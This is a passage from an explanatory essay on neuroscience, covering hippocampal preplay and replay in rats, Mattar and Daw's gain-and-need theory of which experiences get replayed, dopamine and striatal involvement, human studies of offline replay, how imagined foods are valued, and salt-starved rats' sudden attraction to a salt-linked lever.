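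Dragoi and Tonegawa followed this up in 2013 with rats that explored several new tracks, and reported that different sets of sequences matched different tracks. They estimated that the hippocampus could hold sequences ready for at least 15 future experiences, according to a summary by RIKEN, a Japanese research institute that is a partner in their research centre. Grosmark and Buzsáki (2016), in *Diversity in neural firing dynamics supports both rigid and learned hippocampal sequences*, suggest how both sides could be partly right. They found that sequences in a new environment combined two groups of neurons. The faster-firing cells were less specific to particular places and changed little between the sleep before the experience and the sleep after it. The slower-firing cells changed more, and became highly specific to places during exploration. A recording could therefore contain some order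 from before the experience and much that the animal learned during it.

### How a sequence can come ready-made

Preplay, if genuine, could happen without mice foreseeing a track, because a network may already produce certain sequences and then use some of them to represent the next new place. Dragoi favours this explanation. He thinks external cues mainly select sequences from an existing repertoire, and learning then makes the resulting place fields sharper and more stable.

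Breffle and colleagues show how little the network needs to start with. They simulated neurons that belong at random to overlapping clusters, with connections inside the clusters. In their main example there were 15 clusters, and each neuron belonged to 1.25 of them on average. The network had no map of the track and couldn't learn. It produced preplay as follows:

1. When the simulated animal runs, every neuron receives signals that grow or fade steadily along the track, as signals from landmarks at either end might. Their strength depends partly on a neuron's clusters, so neurons that share a cluster tend to have nearby place fields.
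2. When the animal sleeps, the researchers switch off the location signals. Random firing occasionally sets off a burst, which spreads through a cluster and into others that overlap with it.
3. The burst therefore tends to pass through groups of cells with neighbouring fields. When the researchers decode it using place fields from the run, they get a path along the track.

The best matches came from networks with strong clusters that overlapped just enough for activity to travel between them. Breffle and colleagues also compared the simulated place fields with recordings from rats on their first visit to a W-shaped track. The simulated and recorded fields had similar but not identical properties.

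The network's order exists before the animal reaches a place, and becomes the order of that place when the animal gets there. This is roughly like a cloakroom with numbered hooks, where five guests arrive in turn and each takes the next free hook. The order of the hooks matches the order of the guests, but nobody numbered the hooks with those guests in mind.

*Ripples Make Waves*, a 2011 review, considered whether preplay was planning or a way to prepare groups of neurons for new memories, and found preparation far more plausible. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* gives a more general reason to expect preplay. Ripples depend heavily on the hippocampus's internal connections, which may also influence firing while an animal explores. Some resemblance between firing during ripples and firing during later exploration is therefore unsurprising, even if the animal knows nothing about its next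 environment.

### Food in an arm the rats could not enter

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the glass-door example. Four rats rested for at least an hour and then ran 20 laps on the stem of a T-shaped track. A barrier of wooden bars at the junction blocked both arms, but the rats could see through it. The experimenter then put food at the end of one arm and stood beside it to attract their attention. After at least ten minutes, the rats rested again for an hour or more. The researchers then removed the barrier, let the rats explore both arms, and used the place fields recorded there to decode activity from the earlier rest.

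| Rest period | Arm | Bursts that matched the arm | Matches expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the rats saw the track | Future food arm | 4.74% | 4.56% |
| Before the rats saw the track | Other arm | 4.31% | 3.80% |
| After they saw the food | Food arm | 7.37% | 4.86% |
| After they saw the food | Other arm | 4.41% | 4.22% |

Only the food arm in the later rest period had significantly more matches than expected by chance. All four rats showed this effect, and Bayesian decoding gave almost the same result in the three rats with enough cells to test. The effect is small in absolute terms. Of 1,628 bursts, 120 matched the food arm, compared with about 79 expected by chance.

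The matching sequences represented runs towards the food and runs away from it about equally often, at 7.34 and 7.40 per cent of bursts. Planning a trip to the food would explain the runs towards it, and planning the return to the familiar stem might explain the runs away. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues also suggest that the hippocampus could simulate a path to the goal, then use a reverse sequence to evaluate and learn from it. This would be a biological version of the backward sweep through the corridor. The similar frequencies are compatible with this idea, but they don't show that evaluation or learning took place.

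When the barrier came down, every rat turned first into the arm where it had seen the food, although the food was no longer there. Remembering the food could have been enough to send them there, and they had already spent more time on that side of the stem while the food was visible, before the second rest began. Their choice therefore isn't evidence that preplay had increased the arm's value. The rats that showed the most interest in the food arm also had the most preplay of it, but with only four rats, even a perfect ranking could easily be luck.

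The ready-made explanation fits this result less well than it fits the mice in a box, because it explains why an order of firing could match a place before the first visit, but not immediately why the match should favour the arm with food. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues suggest that an existing group of cells may be more readily assigned to an arm the rat cares about. During the first five minutes with the food in view, bursts contained 1.78 times as much firing from the food arm's future place cells as from the other arm's. The difference was smaller but still present in the next rest period. Seeing the food may have assigned those cells to the arm, and their existing connections then supplied the order. The researchers compared equal numbers of bursts with similar numbers of active cells to check that the higher activity alone could not produce the result.

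The experiment also found that, before the rats had seen the stem, bursts matched it about as often as expected by chance (4.12 per cent against 4.08 per cent). That goes against the strongest form of preplay and makes it more likely that something about seeing the food mattered. A further test would be to rebuild the arm between the rest period and the first visit. The earlier sequences should match the rebuilt arm less well if the hippocampus had been simulating the arm that the rats saw, but the change should make less difference if the visit only assigned existing sequences to a place.

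### Which kinds of preplay would be imagining

The word "preplay" covers three situations, which support very different conclusions about an animal's mind. To count as imagining, a sequence must at least depend on something the animal knows or believes about the event it represents, so firing that would have been the same whatever the animal knew doesn't qualify. Imagination can still be wrong, since a rat could imagine food in an arm that turns out to be empty.

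Firing that matches a place before the animal has any information about it fails this test. The mice in the high-walled box may have had neurons ready to represent a track, but they had no basis for representing the particular track they would later run. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* treats such results as a hint that animals have something like our ability to imagine the future. That comparison goes too far if it means the mice were already thinking about where they would run. At most, the ready-made sequences are material that imagination could use later.

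Firing for a place that an animal has seen but not visited could count as imagining it. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues' rats knew that the arm existed, roughly where it led and that there was food at the end, and their later sequences depended on which arm had contained the food. The student who wants to be a vet is in a similar position. But the rats' sequences would count as imagining the arm only if their content came from what the rats saw, and the experiment shows only that seeing food affected which arm's cells took part.

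Some researchers also use "preplay" for forward firing just before an animal moves. *Spontaneous Neural Dynamics and Multi-scale Network Organization* applies the word to sequences that occur before a rat runs a path it has already learned. Pfeiffer and Foster's sequences towards the home well are of this kind, though the two researchers didn't call them preplay. These sequences are the best candidates for imagining, in the limited sense of simulating a possible future, because they changed with the rat's destination and could combine a new starting point with a remembered goal. They represented a trip across a floor the rat knew, to a well where it had already drunk chocolate.

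## Whether replay trains value in the brain

Mattar and Daw's 2018 theory is that each time a rat's hippocampus replays a step of the route to a chocolate well, the replay changes how much the rat values going there, as a simulated step does in Dyna. They think the brain probably stores such values outside the hippocampus, in connections between the cortex and the striatum, a deep brain region where dopamine affects learning. But the hippocampus could also replay the route repeatedly without changing these values.

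A rat that pauses for a few seconds between runs can replay only a small share of what it remembers. Mattar and Daw calculated which steps are most worth replaying at each moment, then checked whether rats replay those steps.

### Gain and need

As *Exploring replay* explains, the important thing about an update is whether it changes what the agent does. Replaying a step is useful if it leads the animal to choose better in the place where the step begins, and more useful if the animal will often be there to choose. Mattar and Daw call the improvement per visit the *gain* and the expected number of visits the *need*, with later visits counting for less:

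gain = Σ [π_new(a) − π_old(a)] × Q_new(a)

need = P₀ + γP₁ + γ²P₂ + …

Q_new(a) is the value of action a after the update. The animal chooses a with probability π_old(a) before the update and π_new(a) after it. Σ sums over all the actions available in that place. P₀ is 1 if the animal is there now and 0 if not, P₁ is the probability that it will be there one step from now, and so on. The worth of replaying the step is gain times need.

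Suppose a rat values the left arm of a maze at 0.5 and the right arm at 0.3, and always takes the arm with the higher value. It expects to be back at the junction two and six steps from now. With γ = 0.9, the need is 0.9² + 0.9⁶ = 1.34. If a replayed step would teach the rat that the right arm is worth 0.9, it would switch from the left arm, worth 0.5, to the right, a gain of 0.4.

| What the replay would teach | Effect on choice | Gain | Need | Worth |
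| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right arm is worth 0.9, not 0.3 | Switch to right | 0.4 | 1.34 | 0.54 |
| Left arm is worth 0.7, not 0.5 | None | 0 | 1.34 | 0 |
| Left arm is worth 0.1, not 0.5 | Switch to right | 0.2 | 1.34 | 0.27 |
| Right arm is worth 0.9, but the rat will never return | Switch to right | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Prioritized sweeping ranks updates by the size of the surprise, so it would pass on the good news about the left arm. Here that news is worth nothing, because the rat goes left anyway. The bad news about the left arm is worth replaying only because the right arm is better. If the right arm were worth less than 0.1, the rat would do best to keep going left, and the bad news would have no gain either. (The animals in Mattar and Daw's simulations sometimes chose at random, so they could also gain a little by making a good choice more reliable.)

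### Backward after a surprise, forward before a run

In the ten-state corridor, each state offered only one action, so no replay there could improve a choice. Suppose the agent can also turn back at any point. On leaving state 10, it unexpectedly receives a reward of 1, and V(10) rises to 1. Replaying the step from 9 to 10 would now make the agent less likely to turn back at 9. After that replay, replaying the step from 8 to 9 has a gain too, and so on back to the entrance. Prioritized sweeping produces the same order.

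In an open maze, need concentrates updates on squares that the agent expects to cross on its next trip, so the sequence tends to follow a single path, as replay in rats does. Without need, the same rule could spread updates from the reward into every neighbouring square.

Before a run on a familiar track, little remains to be learned, so gains are small and need matters more. Need is greatest where the agent stands and falls by a factor of γ with each step along its expected route, so replay starts at the agent and moves forward. Mattar and Daw's model requires an extra rule for this, which lets the agent add one more step to the one it has just simulated and use the longer sequence to correct every value along it. Mattar and Daw also gave every step a tiny minimum gain so that the agent would use all 20 of its replays at the start and end of each run, which they justify by noting that the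 world might have changed. When nothing is left to learn, every step has this same minimum gain, so need alone decides the order.

Kamran Diba and György Buzsáki had already found this pattern in rats on a linear track. Of 887 forward sequences, 841 occurred before the run, and of 464 reverse sequences, 395 occurred after it. The theory could also reconcile reports that replay becomes rarer with experience and reports that it becomes more common. As an animal learns a track, gain falls, so the animal replays less overall. But need becomes more concentrated on its usual route, so the remaining replay is more likely to include places on that route.

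Mattar and Daw got these results without fitting their model's settings to the data, which is impressive, but they were explaining existing findings. They also concede that no animal could calculate gain as they define it, because it would have to know the result of an update before deciding whether to make it. The theory describes the best possible use of replay, and a brain would need some rule that approximates it with less computation.

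### Bigger rewards, missing rewards and shocks

In 2016 Ambrose, Pfeiffer and Foster changed the reward at one end of a track while recording from five rats. The rats produced more reverse replay at that end when the reward was four times larger, and less when it was removed. Neither change had much effect on forward replay. A rule based on the size of the surprise would predict more replay after the reward was removed, because that is also surprising. Under Mattar and Daw's theory, replaying the loss has little gain because the rat has nowhere better to go on the track.

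A shock is different because the rat can avoid it by staying put. Wu and colleagues gave four rats shocks at one end of a track. Afterwards, the rats' hippocampal activity traced paths into the shock zone, although the rats didn't then go there. This fits a theory in which animals also learn what to avoid through replay, and it fits poorly with the idea that replay is only a rehearsal of the route an animal is about to take. The rats could equally have been recalling a frightening memory.

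In *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling*, Kleinman and Foster (2025) repeated the fourfold increase, raising the liquid chocolate at one end from 0.1 to 0.4 millilitres. In four rats, a drug could silence dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain area that sends dopamine to the striatum. Without the drug, ripples became more frequent at the improved end and usually less frequent at the unchanged end. The rats also left the unchanged end sooner, as if the same drink had become less attractive by comparison.

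Ripples still increased at the improved end when the dopamine neurons were silenced. On new tracks, silencing them also increased ripples and reverse replay at the unchanged end, but this effect largely disappeared on familiar tracks. So the brain can direct replay towards reward without these neurons, although they seem to help it target the right place. A reviewer of Kleinman and Foster's paper remained concerned that the effects were small and might not hold up in more rats.

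An unexpected reward is both a reward and a prediction error, so most of these experiments can't show which of the two attracts replay. *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* (Roscow, Howe and colleagues, 2025) separated them with a three-armed maze. At first, the arms gave a drink on 75, 50 and 25 per cent of valid visits. Once a rat had learned this, a drink in the 25 per cent arm was much more surprising than the same drink in the 75 per cent arm. The researchers later widened the gap between the best and worst arms, then swapped those two arms.

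Roscow and colleagues fitted a learning program to the choices of six rats over 22 daily sessions, adding different kinds of replay between sessions. Neither random replay nor replay weighted towards high-value choices significantly improved the program's predictions overall. Replaying the choice with the largest recent prediction errors did improve them, even with only one replay between sessions. When the order of trials was shuffled, none of the replay rules helped, so the improvement depended on how the rats' behaviour changed over time. They didn't measure replay in these rats, so the result shows only that something between sessions changed the rats' behaviour roughly as error-driven replay would. The error-driven rule also treated good and bad surprises alike, so the result supports value training in general more than the particular theory of gain and need.

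### Whether reward regions join in

Replay can train value only if it reaches the parts of the brain that store value. Lansink, Goltstein and colleagues (2009), in *Hippocampus leads ventral striatum in replay of place-reward information*, recorded from the hippocampus and the lower part of the striatum at the same time. Cells in the two areas reactivated together during sleep, especially when the hippocampal cell carried information about place and the striatal cell's firing was related to reward. The place cell usually fired first, which is the order value training would require, with the hippocampus supplying a place and the striatum supplying what the animal associates with it. Sosa, Joo and Frank (2019), in *Dorsal and ventral hippocampal sharp-wave ripples activate distinct nucleus accumbens networks*, found that ripples in different parts of the hippocampus engage different groups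 of striatal neurons, and that the group responding to ripples in the upper part includes neurons tuned to the task and its rewards.

Roscow and colleagues found something similar in three more rats. Of the pairs of hippocampal and striatal cells that reactivated most strongly after the task, 32 per cent included a striatal cell whose firing changed around reward, compared with 14 per cent of the weakest pairs. The strong pairs had been most active as a rat approached a drink it had good reason to expect. Pairs within the striatum instead fired together more after a less expected drink. The first pattern looks like a prediction of reward and the second like a prediction error, both of which are needed to update a value.

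Joint firing doesn't show that any value has changed. Changing a value would take a teaching signal such as dopamine. *VTA neurons coordinate with the hippocampal reactivation of spatial experience* (Gomperts and colleagues, 2015) reported on neurons in the ventral tegmental area that were probably dopamine neurons. According to *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus* (2026), these neurons coordinated with replay while the animals were awake and quiet, but not while they slept. If that is right, value training through dopamine may happen mostly during pauses in waking life, and the sleep replay that Lansink and colleagues recorded may do something else.

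The most direct recent evidence comes from a 2025 preprint, *Ventral Striatal Dopamine Increases following Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples*, which simultaneously recorded ripples in the hippocampus and dopamine in the lower striatum of mice. Dopamine rose after ripples and peaked about 0.3 seconds later, which is the timing an offline update would need. But the study used ripples as a stand-in for replay and did not decode a path from them. Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, found that rats can replay a path without a ripple, and that ripples accompany only parts of the space that replay covers.

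The theory also doesn't quite predict an average rise in dopamine. Simulated steps should produce negative errors as well as positive ones, and almost none once the animal has replayed a path enough, so in a well-trained animal they should roughly cancel. To show that replay teaches value, researchers would have to find a dopamine response that depends on the path, rising when the animal replays a path to newly discovered food and fading with repeated replay. A project presented in 2026, *Dopaminergic Modulation of Selection and Reactivation of Hippocampal Spatial Representations*, combines dopamine measurements with recordings from large groups of hippocampal neurons. But its main question is whether dopamine during a run predicts which paths the animal later replays in reverse, rather than whether replay changes dopamine.

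### What happens when researchers interrupt ripples

If replay trains value, blocking it should slow learning. Researchers can't yet easily remove one replayed path at a time, so they usually interrupt ripples. A computer monitors the hippocampal signal and, as soon as a ripple begins, sends a brief electrical pulse that breaks it up. Control animals receive similar pulses at other moments.

In 2012 Jadhav, Kemere, German and Frank interrupted ripples while rats were awake and learning a W-shaped track. To get food, a rat had to alternate between the two outer arms, returning to the centre each time. The interruptions made the rats worse at choosing the correct outer arm, but they could still learn to return to the centre. This is strong evidence that awake ripples contribute to learning, but weaker evidence about value, because a stored value for turning left can't solve the task when left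 is correct only every other time. The rat has to remember which arm it visited last. Mattar and Daw acknowledge that their model would have to be extended to simulate this experiment.

Kleinman and Foster also cite work in which lengthening ripples improved learning. In *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* (2026), interrupting ripples during rest and sleep made four rats worse at quickly learning new associations by fitting them into what they already knew. That kind of learning sounds more like building a body of knowledge than adjusting values. Interrupting a ripple blocks everything it does, so these experiments can show that ripples matter but not why. They may also underestimate the effect of replay, since Widloski and Foster found some replay outside ripples.

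### People who revise a choice while resting

Human studies can come closer to isolating value, because researchers can change a reward without letting people repeat the choice that leads to it. Suppose a volunteer learns that one button leads to a red room and another to a blue room, and that the red room has the larger reward. The researcher then puts her directly into each room, where she discovers that the blue room now has the larger reward. If she learned values only from real steps, she would still press the button for the red room when she returned to the start, because she hasn't pressed either button since the change.

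Many people switch, but that alone doesn't show an offline update, because they could work out the answer when they see the buttons. Gershman, Markman and Otto addressed this in 2014 with four similar behavioural experiments. Giving people a demanding second task made them less likely to revise their choice, and a short rest before the choice reduced this effect. They concluded that people use a world model to train their stored values by replaying and simulating experience. The benefit of rest is the strongest evidence for this, since simulation at decision time wouldn't need a rest beforehand. But rest might also have helped people think more clearly once the buttons appeared.

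In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (2018), Momennejad and colleagues had volunteers learn a two-stage task in a brain scanner, then changed the rewards in the second stage. During breaks, they looked for signs of replay in brain activity patterns associated with the first stage, which the volunteers had not just revisited. People with stronger signs of this reactivation were more likely to revise their choices. People whose brains responded more strongly to prediction errors, positive or negative, also showed more reactivation later.

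This is good evidence that the brain does something useful between learning and choosing. It doesn't show that the brain is updating values, since a person who reactivated the first stage might just remember it better at the next choice. Attention could also explain the result, because more attentive volunteers might both reactivate the first stage more and choose better. Brain scans of this kind are also too slow to show a fast sequence.

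In 2021, Liu and colleagues used a faster method, magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, to study what people learn about paths they have not just taken. If two roads lead to the same shop and someone takes one and finds the shop closed, she should value the other road less too. Different paths in the task also shared outcomes, so people could learn about one path from a reward at the end of another.

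After people received a reward, their brain activity replayed a path they had not just taken, in reverse, with about 160 milliseconds between states. People who showed this replay learned more efficiently about those paths. Both the replay and the learning were stronger for paths where the new information would improve later choices more. This is probably the closest human test of gain and need. The volunteers had already learned the paths and how they connected, so the study shows how value might spread through an environment people already know. It doesn't show people giving value to an outcome they had never encountered.

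### Replay that does not follow preference

In 2019 Carey, Tanaka and van der Meer gave rats a choice between food in one arm of a T-shaped maze and water in the other. The rats were hungry on some days and thirsty on others. They changed their choices to match, but when hungry they tended to replay the water arm, and when thirsty the food arm. This bias was present even before the day's first run.

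This is hard to explain by gain and need. A thirsty rat expects to visit the water arm, so it has little need for the food arm. Replaying the food arm would also have no gain unless it changed the rat's choice, and the rat went on choosing water. Adding uncertainty could rescue the theory, because a rat might benefit from keeping the value of a rarely visited arm up to date in case its thirst passes or the water runs out. That is a reasonable use of replay, but a theory that allowed it freely could explain a bias toward either arm.

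Gillespie and colleagues reached a similar result in 2021 using a maze with eight arms. The rewarded arm kept changing, so the rats had good reason to remember which arm had recently held reward before choosing the next. Their replay favoured arms where they had found reward earlier and places they had not visited for a while, but it did not predict where they went. The researchers concluded that replay was storing past experiences, not directly guiding the next choice.

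That conclusion counts more against decision-time simulation than against offline updates. An agent that trains its values in the background has no reason to simulate only its next move, and a preference for previously rewarded places could come from high gain. The preference for neglected places is harder to explain, because an animal's recent behaviour suggests it has little need for them. Wimmer and colleagues found the same preference in people after feedback.

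Other rats have behaved more as the theory would predict. In Pfeiffer and Foster's arena, the sequences pointed towards the home well. *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples*, a 2022 study, tested whether replay in this kind of task picks up a new goal as the rat learns it or keeps favouring old reward sites, and found that the new goal appeared rapidly. The difference between the tasks may matter, because a trip home in the arena could require a new route each time, while Carey's rats needed no planning to turn left or right at a familiar junction. Replay may support planning when planning is useful and maintain memories when it isn't, which would also fit what Wimmer and colleagues saw before and after choices.

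### Storing memories and building maps

Replay can strengthen a memory without changing the value of anything. If it mainly serves to stop memories from fading, it should favour weak or neglected ones. In *Human hippocampal replay during rest prioritizes weakly learned information*, Schapiro, McDevitt and colleagues (2018) tested people on 15 objects and then scanned them while they rested. The task involved no route to plan and no obvious value to update. The objects that people remembered less well reappeared more often in their hippocampal activity.

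*A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (2026) applies this idea to the sequences seen in rats. In its model, memory links each experience to the context in which it happened. Recalling an experience brings back some of its context, which in turn brings back neighbouring experiences, producing a sequence. Because the links work in both directions, the sequence can run forward or backward. The model produces many of the patterns that others had taken as signs of value learning, even though it doesn't calculate how replay would improve a choice. In this account, replay can still help later behaviour by making memories stronger and better organised.

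On another view, replay builds the map an animal uses to navigate. Bakermans and colleagues (2025) propose that the hippocampus assembles this map from reusable pieces, such as the direction and distance to a landmark or a reward. When a rat discovers a well, replay travels outward from it and attaches the well's relative position to places along the way. A rat that later reaches one of those places can head for the well immediately, even though value has not spread there step by step. In two sets of recordings, replay from newly discovered landmarks preceded and strengthened new firing in distant places. When the landmark moved, the new firing appeared at the same distance and direction from its new position.

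It can be almost impossible to tell from what an animal replays whether replay trains value or a map. Mattar and Daw point out that replay could train a *successor representation*, a map of which places an animal can expect to reach after each action, instead of value. Combining this map with the current reward in each place gives the value of the action. By their measure, updating the map is exactly as useful as the matching update to value, so an animal should replay the same steps in the same order in both cases. Reverse replay after a bigger reward is therefore compatible with training either one.

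A researcher could tell the two explanations apart by changing the reward after the replay. Suppose a rat finds a new food at the end of an arm, then rests long enough to replay the route. The researcher then feeds it the same food in its cage until it no longer wants any. If replay trained a stored value, that value should still draw the rat down the arm on its first trip back, just as the student's feeling about a job outlasts the news that it means working every weekend. A rat using a map or a clear memory of the route should lose interest at once.

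A more demanding experiment would change the replay itself. While the rat rested, a computer would have to decode each replayed path and interrupt only those through the arm with the new food. Before the rat ran the arm again, the researcher would measure the striatum's response at the arm's entrance, then test the rat's choice while briefly silencing the hippocampus to make simulation difficult. If replay trains value, rats with undisturbed replay should show a higher striatal response and choose the arm even with the hippocampus silenced, while rats with interrupted replay of that arm should do neither. If replay only stores memories or builds a map in the hippocampus, silencing the hippocampus at the junction should remove the advantage of undisturbed replay. The silencing would have to be mild enough for the rat still to recognise the junction, which may be the hardest part to get right.

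## How an imagined event is scored and how the score is stored

A rat that replays a path to chocolate has tasted chocolate before, but a person who imagines tea-flavoured jelly for the first time has no memory of eating it, so her score for it must come from another source. That source matters because the stored value can be no more accurate than the score it is based on.

### Foods that nobody had tasted

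In 2013 Helen Barron, Raymond Dolan and Timothy Behrens made 13 new foods by combining pairs of familiar ones. These included tea jelly and a raspberry and avocado smoothie. Nineteen volunteers could look at the foods but not taste or smell them. While in a brain scanner, the volunteers chose between pairs of the foods. They then bid for the foods in an auction that measured how much they valued each one.

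The volunteers had no stored value for the taste of onion mints. The researchers suspected that they worked one out by imagining both ingredients at once. To test this, they used the fact that a group of neurons responds less strongly if it has just been active. If imagining tea jelly uses the neurons that represent tea, the brain's response to tea jelly should be weaker straight after tea than straight after avocado. The volunteers learned to associate each food with abstract shapes, so the researchers could prompt them to imagine a food without showing anything that looked like it. The response was weaker after a related ingredient in both the hippocampus and the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is active when people judge how much they want something.

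Imagining the combination also seemed to link its ingredients. Afterwards, thinking of tea weakened the response to jelly in the medial prefrontal cortex. This link tended to be stronger in people who valued the new foods more, even after the researchers allowed for how much those people valued the ingredients. A correlation of about 0.5 in 19 people is weak evidence, but it suggests the volunteers had both ingredients in mind while valuing the combination.

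Another 19 volunteers tasted each food beforehand. Their scans showed fewer signs that they were assembling the foods from ingredients, as expected if they could remember the taste. In the first group, these signs faded during the session, even though those volunteers had still tasted nothing. Barron and her colleagues suggested that repeated imagining could substitute for tasting and train the brain's values in a similar way. But the fading shows only that people no longer had to assemble tea jelly from its parts, and they could have a ready-made image of it without wanting it more.

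### Where the score could come from

To score an imagined event, the brain has to respond to the combination of things in it, because simply averaging their stored values can misjudge the whole. If someone values onions at 0.6 and mints at 0.8, the average for onion mints is 0.7, but most people would value them much lower. Benoit, Paulus and Schacter (2019), in *Forming attitudes via neural activity supporting affective episodic simulations*, cite an earlier brain-scanning study with a similar implication. In that study, activity in the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex tracked how pleasant people expected an imagined scene to be, even after accounting for how much they valued the separate things in it.

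The score could also come from the body. Picturing an onion mint might turn someone's stomach a little, and the brain could treat that feeling as a small punishment. Or the brain could have learned to predict which innate responses an event will bring, and innate circuits could react to that prediction without any feeling in the stomach.

In everyday life, these sources usually match. Someone who has always loved jelly has a high stored value for it, and her mouth waters when she thinks of it. To tell the sources apart, researchers need an outcome that suddenly becomes good for an animal that has only known it as bad.

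### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, found such a case in rats. A metal lever came out of the cage wall with a sound, and a tube then squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

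One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate a severe shortage of salt, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the salt lever came out, this time without salt water. The first time it appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They showed no new interest in the other two levers. When they tasted the salt water again later that day, they mostly reacted as rats do to something pleasant. After several days with normal salt levels, the rats again found the lever partly repulsive, although they hadn't tasted such strong salt water since the test.

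Ordinary value learning would have been too slow. Suppose the lever has a stored value of −1, strong salt water is now worth 1 to the rat, and the step size α is 0.3. The first pleasant taste would raise the lever's value to −1 + 0.3 × 2 = −0.4, and the second to −0.4 + 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.02. A rat relying on stored value would therefore avoid the lever until it had enjoyed the salt water twice. The real rats changed their behavior without any such pleasant taste. DreamerV3's reward predictor would probably have the same problem, because every experience of this salt water had been bad.

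The effect also occurs without levers. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes earlier experiments in which rats learned to associate a sour or bitter flavour with salt. Once they were short of salt, they sought out and drank the flavour by itself, before they had tasted any salt in that state. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in another. When both compartments were empty, rats that were short of salt preferred the salt compartment and the others preferred the water compartment. Their preferences reversed when the experimenters switched which rats were short of salt.

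The innate reward signal for salt reverses when the body runs short of it. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons fired below their resting rate when rats with normal salt levels tasted a salty solution. When the rats were short of salt, the same neurons responded to it even more strongly than they had to sugar. This explains why the taste became pleasant, but the rats in Robinson and Berridge's experiment changed their behaviour before they tasted the salt. The sight and sound of the lever must somehow have reached a system that had information about the body's new state. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Frederick Toates proposed in the 1980s that a cue's attraction depends on the animal's current bodily state as well as on what it has learned.

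The rats' visible bodily reactions came too late to explain why they approached the lever. More than 80 per cent of the rats stuck out their tongues or licked their paws at the lever, as they would for a pleasant taste, but they did this near the end of the lever's appearances, and they had approached it within seconds. A faster reaction that nobody could see, such as a change in heart rate, might have come early enough to explain the approach.

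### A learned prediction with an innate response

Steven Byrnes, who studies motivation in the brain with a view to controlling the motives of future AI, took up the rats in an online forum. Byrnes (2020), in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, considers whether the brain could run its true reward system on an imagined event. He doubts it, because innate reward depends on hormones, thousands of pain receptors and calculations involving millions of neurons, and the brain can't easily run all of that on a hypothetical case. He suggests this instead:

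1. Whenever the rat tastes salt, the signal from its tongue trains a predictor to recognise the brain activity that came just before.
2. When the lever comes out, it evokes that activity again, and the predictor signals that salt is likely.
3. Innate circuits receive this signal along with information about how much salt the body has. If the body is short of salt, they respond with a reward.

In this account, the rat makes the same prediction whether it flees the lever one day or nibbles it another, and only the innate response changes. Byrnes later marked the post outdated. Its replacement, *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), keeps the general idea but separates two kinds of learned prediction. The brain learns a general prediction of value from past rewards, and it also learns hundreds of narrower predictions of bodily responses, such as salivation or nausea. Innate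 circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem can respond to the narrower predictions according to what the body needs.

Byrnes originally described the rats as pursuing a plan to get salt, but he corrected this because nibbling the lever never brought any. The salt water used to arrive whatever the rat did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an expected taste can get a new score before the animal has experienced it as good, but not that the rats simulated a way to reach it. The lever was also in front of them, so they didn't have to imagine anything distant.

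Rats do worse when the outcome is a few steps away. In experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then made the rats thirsty and disconnected both devices. Only rats that had previously drunk the sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever more than they pulled the chain. The others behaved as though they didn't know that sugar water is better than dry food for a thirsty rat.

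Byrnes thinks timing could explain the difference. The salt lever stayed out for 8 seconds, and the salt water came the instant it withdrew. A rat that pressed the sugar-water lever still had to walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He proposes that predictions of bodily responses fade over a few seconds or steps, while predictions of value reach much further ahead. This fits an odd result in Balleine's early work. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it when full, but they seldom opened the flap to get the food. The stored value of pressing was still high, and their lack of appetite seemed to take effect only at the last step.

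Dickinson told a similar story about himself. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he set off for more watermelon because he was thirsty, and felt no nausea until he could see the stalls. Similarly, if Byrnes is right, when the student who wants to be a vet just thinks about a job ten years away, the thought may get its score mainly from stored value. Picturing herself in a cold barn at three in the morning, as if she were there now, might also provoke the innate responses. In January 2026 Byrnes added that some bodily predictions in people seem to reach further than the watermelon story suggests.

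None of this settles how the rats did it. Byrnes mentions another explanation, which he thinks is less likely. The rats may sometimes have been slightly short of salt while growing up, and their feed was probably slightly salty. They could then have learned that salt is good when they need it and extended this to very strong salt water, with no special role for innate circuits. Different tastes may also follow different rules, so the delay may not be the only reason salt and sugar water gave different results.

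### Liking a place after an imagined meeting

In the salt experiment, the rats' new score lasted only as long as the shortage that produced it, or not much longer. Imagination can train value only if a score remains after the imagining ends.

Benoit and colleagues asked volunteers to list 100 familiar places and 150 people they knew, including some they strongly liked and some they strongly disliked. The researchers paired 28 places that each volunteer felt neutral about with 14 liked and 14 disliked people. In a brain scanner, each volunteer imagined meeting each person at the paired place, for example a close friend at a bus stop, and repeated the scene three times, adding detail. Outside the scanner, the volunteers rated the people and places again, one at a time.

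In the first study, with 18 people, liking rose more for places where participants had imagined people they liked than for places where they had imagined people they disliked (d = 0.87). Here d is the average difference divided by how much it varies from person to person. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 0.87 means that about four in five people show the effect. A preregistered replication with 30 people found a slightly smaller effect (d = 0.69). The replication also matched the liked and disliked people for familiarity. The first study hadn't matched them well, but its effect remained after statistical adjustment for the mismatch.

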